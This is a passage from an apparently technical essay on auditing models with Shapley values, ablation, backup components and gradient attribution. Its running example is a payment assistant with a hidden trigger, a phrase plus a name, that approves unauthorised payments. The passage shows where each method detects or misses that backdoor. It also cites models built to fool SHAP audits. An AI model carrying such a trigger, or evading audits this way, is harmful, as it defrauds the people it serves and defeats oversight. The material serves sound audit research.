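The scores so far depend on using an empty request as the baseline. The table adds two other baselines: a routine authorised payment, and a random request in which all eight combinations are equally likely.

| Baseline | Case 1, (0,1,1) | Case 2, (1,1,1) | Case 3, (0,0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty request, (0,0,0) | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Authorised payment, (1,0,0) | −2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 0 |
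| Uniform random request | −5/24, 7/24, 7/24 | 5/24, 1/12, 1/12 | −11/24, −1/12, −1/12 |

With the random baseline, A scores −5/24 in case 1, although adding an authorisation to that request would change nothing. The assistant approves 5/8 of random requests. If we learn only that a request has no authorisation, the chance of approval falls to 1/4, a drop of 3/8. If we already know that the phrase is present, the chance falls from 3/4 to 1/2, and the drop is the same if we know instead that the name is present. If we know that both are present, approval is certain with or without an authorisation. The weighted average is (1/3)(−3/8) + (1/3)(−1/4) = −5/24.

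This is a reasonable account of the decision, in which the missing authorisation counted towards refusal and the trigger outweighed it. But it is not a prediction of what would happen if someone edited the request.

### What to put in place of a missing feature

A random baseline raises a further problem when features are correlated, as they nearly always are. Suppose a loan model uses income and tax paid, and we want v(S) for a set S that contains only income. We could draw the tax figure from the whole population, or only from people with the same income. Researchers call these the interventional and the conditional versions:

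- interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ], where X_rest follows its overall distribution;
- conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ], where X_rest follows its distribution among inputs that match x on S.

The two versions agree if the features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a small example to show how much they can differ when the features are dependent. The model is f = x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ that the model ignores. One toss of a fair coin sets both features to 0 or 1, and in the input being explained both are 1. The model's output is 1 and its average output is 1/2, so the difference to divide between the features is 1/2.

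In the interventional version, fixing x₂ doesn't change the distribution of x₁, so v({x₂}) = 1/2, while v({x₁}) = 1. The scores are therefore 1/2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. In the conditional version, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so v({x₂}) is also 1. Whichever feature is added first gets the full 1/2, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/4, even though the model never uses x₂.

Janzing and colleagues regard this as a mistake. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers entered into the program. Changing the income field on a form doesn't change the tax field, however income and tax are related in the world. To find out what a field does, we should therefore set it and let the others vary as they normally would. We don't need to know how the real attributes cause one another. By this reasoning, some of SHAP's code was better than the theory behind it, because Scott Lundberg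 and Su-In Lee defined their scores with the conditional version in 2017 but approximated them with the interventional one, which was easier to compute.

Aas and colleagues start from the conditional definition and treat the same approximation as an error. They want v(S) to be the best guess at the model's output given the inputs in S, and knowing income improves our guess about tax. The interventional version also requires running the model on unrealistic inputs. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, one column of a dataset is the product of two others. Replacing it with an independent value almost always produces an input that could not exist, and the model was not trained on such inputs.

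The choice matters in practice. Aas and colleagues trained a model to predict mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, their conditional method ranked a group of features as the largest reason for a higher predicted risk, while SHAP's standard approximation ranked the same group as the largest reason for a lower risk.

Both teams ran simulations that favoured their own version, but each team assumed its version was correct when it chose what to measure against. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took the correct score to be a feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is what the interventional version gives by definition. Aas and colleagues measured error as the distance from the exact conditional values. In one test with ten features, SHAP's approximation had an average error of 1.182, and their best method had an average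 error of 0.199. This shows that their method estimates conditional values well, but it isn't evidence about whether conditional values are the right ones to use.

Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right version depends on the purpose. They recommend the interventional version for people who want to know how a particular model behaves. They trained a linear model on records from a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten features to their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost inevitable, because a feature's interventional score in a linear model equals the change from setting that feature to its mean, but it shows which version to use for that purpose.

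Chen and colleagues prefer the conditional version for people who use a model to study the world. They took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a model of a type that tends to use only one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to informative genes that the model had left out, which is what a biologist choosing genes for the next experiment would want. An auditor studies the model itself, so by the same reasoning the interventional version is better for most audits, with one important exception.

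### Proxies

The exception is a model that uses one feature as a stand-in for another. Suppose a lender approves applicants only if they have good credit and belong to a favoured group. Half of applicants have good credit, and half, independently, belong to the group, so the average approval rate is 1/4. If approval counts as 1, an approved applicant is 3/4 above the average, and the Shapley values divide that difference equally, giving credit and group 3/8 each.

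Now suppose everyone in the group, and nobody else, belongs to a certain club, and the lender's model uses club membership instead. Its decisions stay the same. In the interventional version, the club scores 3/8 and the group scores 0, so an auditor who looked only at the group's score would find no discrimination. In the conditional version, the group and the club score 1/6 each and credit rises to 5/12. The group's influence is visible, but its score is less than half what it was. Kumar and colleagues object to this effect, in which two audits of the same decisions can produce different figures because one lists a redundant column.

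The conditional version can give a nonzero score to a feature that the model doesn't receive. Chen and colleagues trained a model on data from 25,535 people to predict whether someone would die within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, but it still got a substantial conditional score because it correlates with the other features. They suggest using such scores to check whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute, though they add that a simple check of correlations could show the same thing.

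However, the conditional version also gives credit to harmless correlations. In the earlier example of a company that sends its requests only on Fridays, it will give the day some of the credit for the approvals. An auditor who blocked Friday payments as a result would not have removed the trigger. The conditional score is better for finding features to investigate than for showing that a model uses them.

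Other variants use causal knowledge to determine which correlations receive credit. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed, count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. Causal Shapley values keep all the orders but change v to reflect what would happen to the other features in the real world if someone set the features in S. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) presents the two ideas as independent, so one can use either or both. For the model f = x₁ with its exact copy x₂, they give the following results.

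| Version | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Causal, if x₁ causes x₂ | 1/2 | 0 |
| Causal, if x₂ causes x₁ | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Asymmetric conditional, if x₁ causes x₂ | 1/2 | 0 |
| Asymmetric conditional, if x₂ causes x₁ | 0 | 1/2 |

If x₁ is a person's occupation and x₂ is their gender, which steered them into it, the asymmetric version attributes the whole decision to gender, as some auditors of discrimination would want. But the scores then depend on a causal assumption about society that no one can confirm from the model alone, and people who make different assumptions will get different scores.

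Sarpong and Commey describe "manifold-aware" Shapley values, a compromise that needs no causal assumptions. These values compute the interventional quantity but fill in missing features only with realistic combinations, which avoids impossible inputs. The drawback for an auditor is that this may exclude a trigger, because a trigger is a combination that hardly ever occurs in normal use.

### Objections to the scores as explanations

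Kumar and colleagues conclude that neither version works as a general measure of importance. The conditional version requires estimates of up to 2ⁿ different distributions. The interventional version depends on how the model handles unrealistic inputs, which a dishonest developer can exploit. They cite Dylan Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on realistic inputs but not on the artificial ones SHAP generates by sampling, so the explanations looked fair. Chen and colleagues reply that having two versions isn't a flaw, since each is meaningful for the right purpose. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but developers can still game the interventional version.

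Some of the other objections apply even when features are independent. If a model multiplies its inputs, and each input averages zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output. For the input (10, 1, 0.1), the output is 1 and each feature scores 1/3, even though the inputs differ greatly in size. The shares are equal because the average product stays at zero until all the features are fixed, so each feature's contribution depends on all the others. This is a defensible way to share credit, but the scores don't show which input is unusual.

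Shapley values are also an unreliable guide to what a person should change. Kumar and colleagues use the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, and the average output is 0, so x has a Shapley value of +2. Any change to x would lower this person's output, because 2 is the maximum, but the positive score might lead them to raise x. The Shapley value compares their output with the average and doesn't show how the output would change if x moved from its current value.

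The average can also be an odd thing to compare with. The payment assistant's average output on random requests is 5/8, an answer it never gives. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which data scientists who used SHAP often misunderstood its output and trusted it anyway. They also cite a study that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. Misuse by some users is weak evidence against a definition, but it's a good reason to be cautious about scores reported without an explanation of what they compare.

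### High scores for irrelevant features

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva criticize Shapley values on more basic grounds. They judge the values by relevance, where a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that fixes the decision. They originally wanted to compare SHAP's approximations with exact Shapley values on classifiers for which exact computation is feasible, and found that the two rankings of features almost never matched. They then compared the exact values with relevance and found that these disagreed too.

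*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) includes a rule that behaves like an alarm with a power switch and three sensors. The alarm sounds if the switch is on and exactly one sensor is off. Suppose the switch and all three sensors are on, so the alarm is silent. With all three sensors on, it would be silent whether the switch was on or off, so the switch is irrelevant. But if all 16 combinations are equally likely, the switch has the largest Shapley value, 0.17, while each sensor has a value of −0.12.

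A relevant feature can also score zero. Suppose a rule outputs x₁ if x₃ is 0, and x₂ if x₃ is 1. When all three are 1, x₃ is relevant because x₂ and x₃ together fix the output. But the positive and negative contributions of x₃ cancel, so it scores exactly 0. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such failures exist for arbitrarily many features.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) measures how common these failures are by checking all 65,534 rules with four yes-or-no features that don't always give the same output. In 99.67% of the rules, an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score on at least one input. In 61.72%, an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one on some input, and in 1.90% an irrelevant feature gets the top score. These figures count a rule if it fails on any of its 16 inputs. Out of about a million pairs of a rule and an input, an irrelevant feature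 outscores a relevant one in about 10% and gets the top score in 0.16%.

For larger rules, the proofs give little information about frequency. With five features, their lower bound guarantees only 14 rules, out of about 4.3 billion, in which a relevant feature scores 0. The authors call these bounds loose, and real models are not random rules. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected the paper, and the authors recommend reading the public reviews. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) also responds to possible criticisms, including that its example classifiers are too simple and that other definitions of Shapley values exist. It answers the second by saying that the definition it uses is well established.

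A defender of Shapley values can accept these proofs and still deny that they refute the method. Relevance concerns one decision, while a Shapley value with a random baseline averages over many inputs. The alarm's switch has no effect when all the sensors are on, but it does have an effect in other situations, which the average includes. The critics have a fair complaint about how supporters have described the method. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, early advocates of Shapley values for explaining models, wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. The dummy axiom guarantees this only for a feature that has no influence on any combination, so readers who take the sentence to be about the decision being explained will be misled.

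This supposed defect can be useful to an auditor. The logical explanations of a routine authorised payment, (1,0,0), do not include the trigger phrase, but with the uniform baseline the phrase scores −1/24. In the interventional version, any score other than 0 proves that the model depends on the feature somewhere, because a feature that never affects the output always scores 0. If every combination of features is admissible, the auditor can therefore detect the trigger from the scores for an ordinary payment.

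The evidence nearly disappears with a realistic baseline. Suppose half of requests have an authorisation, and the phrase and the name each appear independently in one request in a thousand. The phrase then scores about −1/6,000,000 in the same payment. A program that estimates scores from a few thousand sampled requests would almost certainly return 0. Even a true score of 0 would prove nothing, as the example of x₃ shows.

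### Scores built from logical explanations

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, who had criticized Shapley values, argue in *The Explanation Game* (2025) that their negative results are no reason to abandon Shapley values in explanations. They propose a new definition of the scores. The formula can stay the same because the problem comes from the characteristic function v.

The simplest repair sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S are enough to determine the decision, and to 0 otherwise. This requires no baseline distribution. An irrelevant feature always scores 0, because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient. A relevant feature always scores more than 0, because it completes at least one minimal sufficient set. For the payment assistant, the scores are (0, 1/2, 1/2) in case 1 and (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) in case 2, the same as with the empty baseline. In case 3 they are again (2/3, 1/6,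 1/6), whereas the empty baseline gives only zeros.

Researchers have developed several versions of this idea. The definition in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) avoids all the known cases of misleading scores and needs only small changes to existing software. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) also uses the Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power that gives every set of other features equal weight instead of averaging over orders. Applied to the simple repair in case 2, the index gives A 3/4 and P and N 1/4 each. These scores add up to 5/4, so the index does not satisfy efficiency. The same paper extends logical explanations to models with numerical outputs by checking whether the output stays similar rather than identical. It also relates these explanations to adversarial examples, small edits that change a model's answer.

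A related proposal comes from research on which records in a relational database are responsible for a query's answer. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) defines a record's responsibility as a sum of weights over the minimal sets of records that support the answer and contain that record. Each measure defined this way is also the Shapley value of a suitable game. When these measures are applied to classifiers, with minimal sets of features in place of records, irrelevant features score zero.

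*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) surveys the logical alternatives to SHAP. Marques-Silva presented a successor called nuSHAP in a 2026 conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*.

The repaired scores can take a lot of computation because they require finding which sets of features fix the decision. In their first paper on the subject, Huang and Marques-Silva argued that for one class of logical circuits, there is probably no fast algorithm for any score that respects relevance, although there is one for ordinary Shapley values. Large neural networks are much harder to analyse than those circuits.

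The repairs also remove the one advantage ordinary Shapley values had over logical explanations in a search for triggers. On a routine authorised payment, the repaired scores for (A, P, N) are exactly (1, 0, 0). These scores correctly explain why the assistant approved the payment, but they would be the same if the assistant had no trigger.

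## Ablation: removing the input

A Shapley value averages what a feature adds at every position in every order. Ablation looks only at the last position. It starts with the complete input, takes one feature away and measures how much the output changes. If F is the set of all features and v(S) is the output when the model has only the features in S, the importance score of feature i is

aᵢ = v(F) − v(F without i)

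In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) trace 26 explanation methods, including SHAP, to the idea of removing features. They compare this idea with the philosopher John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", which holds that if two situations differ in only one circumstance, and an effect occurs only where that circumstance is present, the circumstance is at least part of the cause.

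The best argument for ablation is that it is a direct experiment on the model. Anyone with access to the model can repeat it, and one sentence can state the result, such as "without this feature, the output falls by this much." It also takes few runs. A model with 500 features needs 501, one with the complete input and one for each removal, whereas exact Shapley values can require all 2⁵⁰⁰ sets of features. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that some researchers have also proposed ablation as the gold standard of evidence inside neural networks.

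### What takes the feature's place

Most models need a value for every feature, so the tester has to replace the removed value with another one, and the choice of replacement slightly changes what the test measures.

Researchers can delete words from a text input because a language model accepts inputs of any length. Deleting them shows what the model would have done if the user had not written them. Replacing the words with a placeholder avoids broken sentences, but it works only if the model treats the placeholder as neutral.

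Setting a feature to zero shows what the model would do with that value. For the payment assistant, zero means that the phrase or authorisation is absent, which is what we want. But for a loan applicant, an income of zero is itself striking information. Some developers get round this by zeroing features at random during training, so the model learns to treat zero as a missing value.

Replacing a feature with its mean shows what the model would do with a typical value, but the mean of a yes-or-no feature is neither yes nor no. Covert and colleagues don't count blurring part of an image as full removal, because a blurred mountain is still recognisable as a mountain.

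A tester can also replace a feature's value with values from other inputs and average the results. This shows how much the output depends on the feature having its original value rather than another that occurs in practice. As with Shapley values, the tester can draw replacements from all inputs or only from those that match on the other features.

Permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, does this for a whole dataset. The tester measures the model's average error, shuffles one feature's column so that each row gets another row's value, and measures the error again without retraining. The increase is the feature's score, which describes the model's average reliance on the feature, not its reliance in any single decision. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, instead use the ratio of the two errors, which they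 call model reliance. A ratio of 2 means shuffling the feature doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means it makes no difference.

In the same mix of payment requests as in the last section, half are authorised, and the phrase and the name each appear independently in one request in a thousand. If we count a changed decision as an error, shuffling the authorisations causes errors in about half of all decisions, while shuffling the phrase causes about one in a million. The phrase matters only in unauthorised requests that contain the name, which are one in 2,000, and even in those it is usually absent both before and after the shuffle.

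Finally, a tester can drop the feature and train a new model without it. This shows what the feature adds to the rest of the data, but not what the original model uses. As Fisher and colleagues point out, the result compares two models, so it does not measure how much either of them relies on the feature. If two columns hold the same information, a model may use only the first, but dropping that column and retraining does not reduce performance because the new model will use the second.

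Fisher and colleagues go further and consider every model of a given type that predicts nearly as well as the best, reporting the highest and lowest reliance among them. They applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. They could not run COMPAS, so they studied models that predicted its scores. They concluded that race, sex and proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors. To conclude this, they had to assume that at least one of their models relied on those features as much as COMPAS does, which outsiders can't check.

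### Removing one feature and restoring one

In case 1, (0,1,1), an unauthorised payment gets through because of the trigger. Setting the authorisation to zero changes nothing, since it is already zero. Setting either the phrase or the name to zero turns the approval into a refusal. The scores for A, P and N are therefore 0, 1 and 1. Each half of the trigger gets full credit for the approval, so the scores sum to 2, although the output is only 1 higher than for an empty request. In case 2, (1,1,1), the assistant still approves after any single removal, so all three features score 0.

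The opposite experiment starts with an empty input and restores one feature:

bᵢ = v({i}) − v(∅)

| Case | Scores for removing A, P, N | Scores for restoring A, P, N |
|---|---|---|
| 1: (0,1,1), approve | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2: (1,1,1), approve | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 3: (0,0,0), refuse | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Removal tests whether a feature is necessary, and restoration tests whether it is sufficient. Running only the removal test would reveal no reason for the approval in case 2, and running only the restoration test would reveal none in case 1. Using both tests takes two runs per feature. But neither test identifies the trigger as a reason for the approval in case 2, where it is sufficient only as a pair.

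The results of both tests depend on the baseline. Restoring a feature to an empty input shows only that the feature is enough when everything else is blank, which is weaker than the logical sufficiency defined earlier. For example, suppose an assistant approves authorised payments unless they come from a blocked country. Authorisation would pass the restoration test, although it doesn't guarantee approval.

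Ablation to zero also gives every absent feature a score of zero. In case 3, the payment fails because it has no authorisation. The but-for test detects this by adding authorisation, but ablation to zero cannot, because the feature is already zero. If we instead replace each feature with its value in a routine authorised payment, (1,0,0), the missing authorisation scores −1, meaning its absence lowered the output by 1.

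### Shuffling columns that belong together

Shuffling treats each column as independent of the others. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) give the example of a medical model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The training data contained no pregnant men, so the model has to extrapolate, and the score depends partly on how erratic those extrapolations are.

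They demonstrated the effect with simulated data, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features all had a weight of 1. When all ten features were independent, shuffling ranked those five as equally important. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling ranked them above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2, in both random forests and neural networks. The ranking stayed correct for a linear model, because it extends the same straight line into regions without data.

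The effect can be much larger. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, trained a regression that included products of pairs of features to predict house prices in Boston. Under ordinary shuffling, the share of land zoned for large plots had the highest score, about 220. The score is the increase in average squared error, and the variance of the prices was only about 84, so with that column shuffled the model did much worse than guessing the average price for every house. When they restricted the shuffle to realistic combinations of feature values, the score fell to about 0.72.

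Several methods keep the replacements realistic, but they don't always give the same results. A second method that Borgonovo and colleagues tested gave the same feature a score of 54. Hooker and Mentch recommend either retraining the model or drawing replacements that fit the other features. In their simulations, these alternatives ranked the features in the same order.

But the alternatives also measure something other than how much a model uses a feature. In Hooker and Mentch's equation, raising either of the correlated features by 1 raises the outcome by 1, however correlated they are. Yet Borgonovo and colleagues calculated that each feature's correct score under realistic replacement falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, because each then carries less information that the other lacks.

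The earlier letterhead example shows why this matters to an auditor. In that example, genuine requests contain either both the phrase and the company name or neither. Suppose the letterhead appears in one request in a thousand, and half of requests are authorised.

| What the tester does | Share of decisions that change |
|---|---|
| Shuffles the phrase over all requests | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Shuffles the phrase only among requests that match on the name | none |
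| Drops the phrase and trains a new assistant to copy the old one | none |
| Shuffles the phrase and the name together | about 1 in 1,000 |

The realistic shuffle doesn't detect the phrase's effect because the name determines whether the phrase is present, so every replacement is the same as the original. Retraining doesn't detect it either, because the new assistant can use the name alone. Only the unrealistic shuffle shows that the phrase on its own affects the old assistant's decisions. Shuffling the name and phrase together also reveals the trigger without creating requests with half a letterhead, but the tester has to know which columns to combine.

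Hooker and Mentch's criticism is therefore right when the method is used to learn about the data, but too strong when it is used to audit the model. In a simpler simulation, they trained random forests on data in which the outcome depended only on x₁, while x₂ was correlated with x₁. Shuffling made x₂ look important. This is misleading about the data, but the forests did respond to x₂ in regions where they had no examples. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that one version of the unrestricted score, based on squared changes in output, is zero if and only if the model ignores the feature, which gives an auditor a reason to keep the unrealistic inputs.

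### Ablation inside the model

Researchers also ablate parts of a neural network while it runs. They often choose an attention head, a component of a language model that moves information from one word's position to another. They replace the head's output with some other value, let the rest of the model continue, and measure the effect on the answer. The experiment has the same form as removing an input feature, but researchers use it to study how the model computes its answer.

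Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage that a replacement value can do. It deletes information that the model needed, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The replacement may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the model's other internal values and produce a state that never occurred in training. An importance score should reflect only the deletion, but most methods measure both.

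Their solution is to replace the component's output with whichever constant does the least damage on average. If M(x) is the intact model's answer and M(x; a) is its answer with the component fixed at a, they choose

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L(M(x; a), M(x)) ]

where L measures how far apart the two answers are. Any constant removes all the component's information about the input. If another constant does more damage than a*, lost information cannot explain the difference.

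Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences in which two people go to a shop and one gives something to the other. The model has to supply the recipient's name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as setting the output to zero, 33.0% as much as using the mean, and 17.7% as much as using values from other inputs. By this measure, most of the damage under the usual methods came from spoofing.

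The best constant still depends on the inputs over which the tester averages. Suppose the payment assistant has an internal trigger detector that outputs 1 when both the phrase and the name are present. If every request in the test set contains the trigger, the detector's mean output, its output on any other input in the set, and the least damaging constant are all 1. All three methods then give the detector a score of 0, even if every approval in the set depends on it. Setting the detector's output to 0, or replacing it with the output from a matching request without the trigger, would reveal the dependence.

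Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that zero, mean and borrowed values are all points on one scale. They studied models that judge statements true or false, using pairs of statements that differ in a single fact. Let a and a′ be a neuron's values on a statement and on its opposite, and let v be the replacement. The dose is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ, where m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

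A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the opposite statement. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false version. Then m is 2 and Δ is −2, so setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2. This gives the rest of the model a stronger signal of falsehood than the false version would, instead of removing the signal. The dose also varies between pairs of statements, so a tester who always sets the neuron to zero is averaging over the effects of many different doses.

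### Backup components

Even with a good replacement value, an ablation score can be too low because the rest of the model adjusts. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual sentences. They measured how much each layer directly raised the predicted word's score, and then how much that score fell when they replaced the layer's output. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the replacement should also disrupt later layers that use the output. In their examples, a later attention layer raised the word's score more after the replacement, and some late layers that had been lowering the score lowered it less.

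*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same kind of compensation across model families and sizes when single attention heads were removed. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied widely between prompts, and on some it more than made up for the loss. A tester therefore can't correct ablation scores by adding a fixed percentage.

A backup can completely hide a dependence. Suppose the payment assistant has a main detector, which fires when the phrase and the name are both present, and a backup, which fires when both are present and the main detector doesn't fire. In case 1, if we remove only the main detector, the backup fires and the payment still goes through. If we remove only the backup, nothing changes because it wasn't firing. Each part scores 0 when removed alone, but removing both produces a refusal.

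Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that no score based on measuring parts one at a time in the intact model can always distinguish such a backup from a part that does nothing. Their example from a real model is the name task in GPT-2 small. Three attention heads play a large part in supplying the right name, but removing all three changes the model's preference for that name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads take over. Removing the three main heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

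Gong and colleagues find backup heads by measuring each head's effect in the intact model and again with the main heads removed, then ranking heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, which is worse than chance. The method therefore works well only if the tester already knows which main heads to remove.

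Ahmad and colleagues explain the compensation differently. In their account, some parts of the intact model act as counterweights. They always oppose the main signal in proportion to its strength, so they oppose it less when it weakens, without anything new switching on. For example, if the main part adds 5 to the output and a counterweight subtracts 2, the output is 3. Removing the main part also removes the counterweight's effect, so the output falls by only 3 and the main part looks less important than it is. Across four language models, 68 of the 81 directions they tested responded roughly linearly to the main signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. Their main experiments cover only true-or-false judgments, but they found the same pattern in seven of the ten heads they could test in the name task.

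The two accounts disagree about how the model works, but under either one, a low score from a single removal is poor evidence that a part is unimportant. A high score is more informative but still limited. Joshi and colleagues argue that when removing a group of components changes a model's behaviour, this shows that the particular removal has an effect on the prompts tested, but not that the group is the only mechanism or that the effect will carry over to other prompts.

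Gong and colleagues' two-stage test also works on inputs. In case 2, removing the authorisation raises the phrase's score from 0 to 1. Halpern and Pearl's definition uses the same change of background. An auditor who knows the legitimate reasons for a decision can remove them first and then test the remaining inputs.

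## Attribution from gradients

Ablation needs a separate run of the model for each feature, which takes a long time when the features are the tokens of a long prompt or the parts of a large network. Gradient methods score all the features at once. The gradient of an output f with respect to feature i, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly and everything else stays the same. If the gradient is 3, raising xᵢ by 0.001 raises the output by about 0.003. The software that trains neural networks computes these gradients by working backwards from the output, layer by layer, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every input feature.

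The output has to be a number that can vary smoothly, such as the model's score for "approve", because a bare yes or no has no useful slope. The inputs have to vary smoothly too. Words don't, but a language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the gradient can be taken with respect to those numbers.

In a linear model such as f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradients are the weights, and a feature contributes its weight times its value. *Gradient times input*, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, extends this to other models. It estimates how much the output would fall if xᵢ went to zero, assuming the slope stays constant. For a token, the score is the sum of these products over the numbers in its embedding.

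The formula that gave the Shapley values of the payment rule, f = A + PN − APN, also works for values between 0 and 1, so we can differentiate it:

∂f/∂A = 1 − PN, ∂f/∂P = N(1 − A), ∂f/∂N = P(1 − A)

In case 1, (0,1,1), the gradients for A, P and N are (0, 1, 1). In case 3, (0,0,0), they are (1, 0, 0). In both cases, the features with nonzero gradients are the ones that pass the but-for test, because this formula changes at a constant rate as any one feature goes from 0 to 1. In case 2, (1,1,1), the decision is overdetermined and all three gradients are zero, so gradients, like the but-for test, identify no feature that the decision depends on.

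The gradient also has a problem called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, but setting x to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0, so ablation detects a dependence that the gradient misses.

### Integrated Gradients

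Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, Integrated Gradients, is to average the gradient over a whole journey from a baseline to the actual input. With x′ for the baseline, the score of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from x′ to x, with all features changing together. The integral is the average gradient along this line, and the factor in front is how much the feature changes. In practice, a program averages the gradients at 20 to 300 points along it. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), as Shapley values do.

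In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 1/2, by the distance, 2, gives x an attribution of 1, which is the full change in output.

In case 2, with the empty request as the baseline, A, P and N all equal α at each point. The gradient for A is 1 − α², which averages 2/3. The gradients for P and N are each α(1 − α), which averages 1/6.

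| Case | Gradients for A, P, N | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients from (0,0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: (0,1,1), approve | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 2: (1,1,1), approve | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 3: (0,0,0), refuse | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The last column is identical to the Shapley values with the same baseline. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) prove in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that the two methods always agree if the function is a sum of products in which no variable has a power above 1, plus any terms that each involve only one variable. For every other function, they disagree on some inputs.

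### Where the path makes a difference

Integrated gradients and Shapley values disagree on f = x₁²x₂ at (1,1), with a baseline of (0,0). At the point (α,α) on the straight line from the baseline to the input, the gradient for x₁ is 2α² and the gradient for x₂ is α². These average 2/3 and 1/3 over the line, which are the integrated gradients attributions. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, because the output stays at zero until both features are present, so the feature added second gets all the credit, and each feature comes second in one of the two possible orders.

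*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares Shapley values and Integrated Gradients geometrically. With three features, the possible inputs between the baseline and the actual input fill a box. Shapley values average over paths along the box's edges, where one feature changes completely at a time, while Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal. If we split each feature's change into many small steps and compute Shapley values for the steps, each feature's total approaches its Integrated Gradients attribution.

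Neither path is clearly better. For f = (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5,1), Integrated Gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi find the proportional split a bit more principled. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1,3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the input that limits the output, while the Shapley values are 1/2 each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these attributions "somewhat subjective".

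*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan et al., 2017) argues that the straight line from the baseline to the input is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that each single out integrated gradients. Like Shapley values, the method therefore follows from axioms that one can accept or reject.

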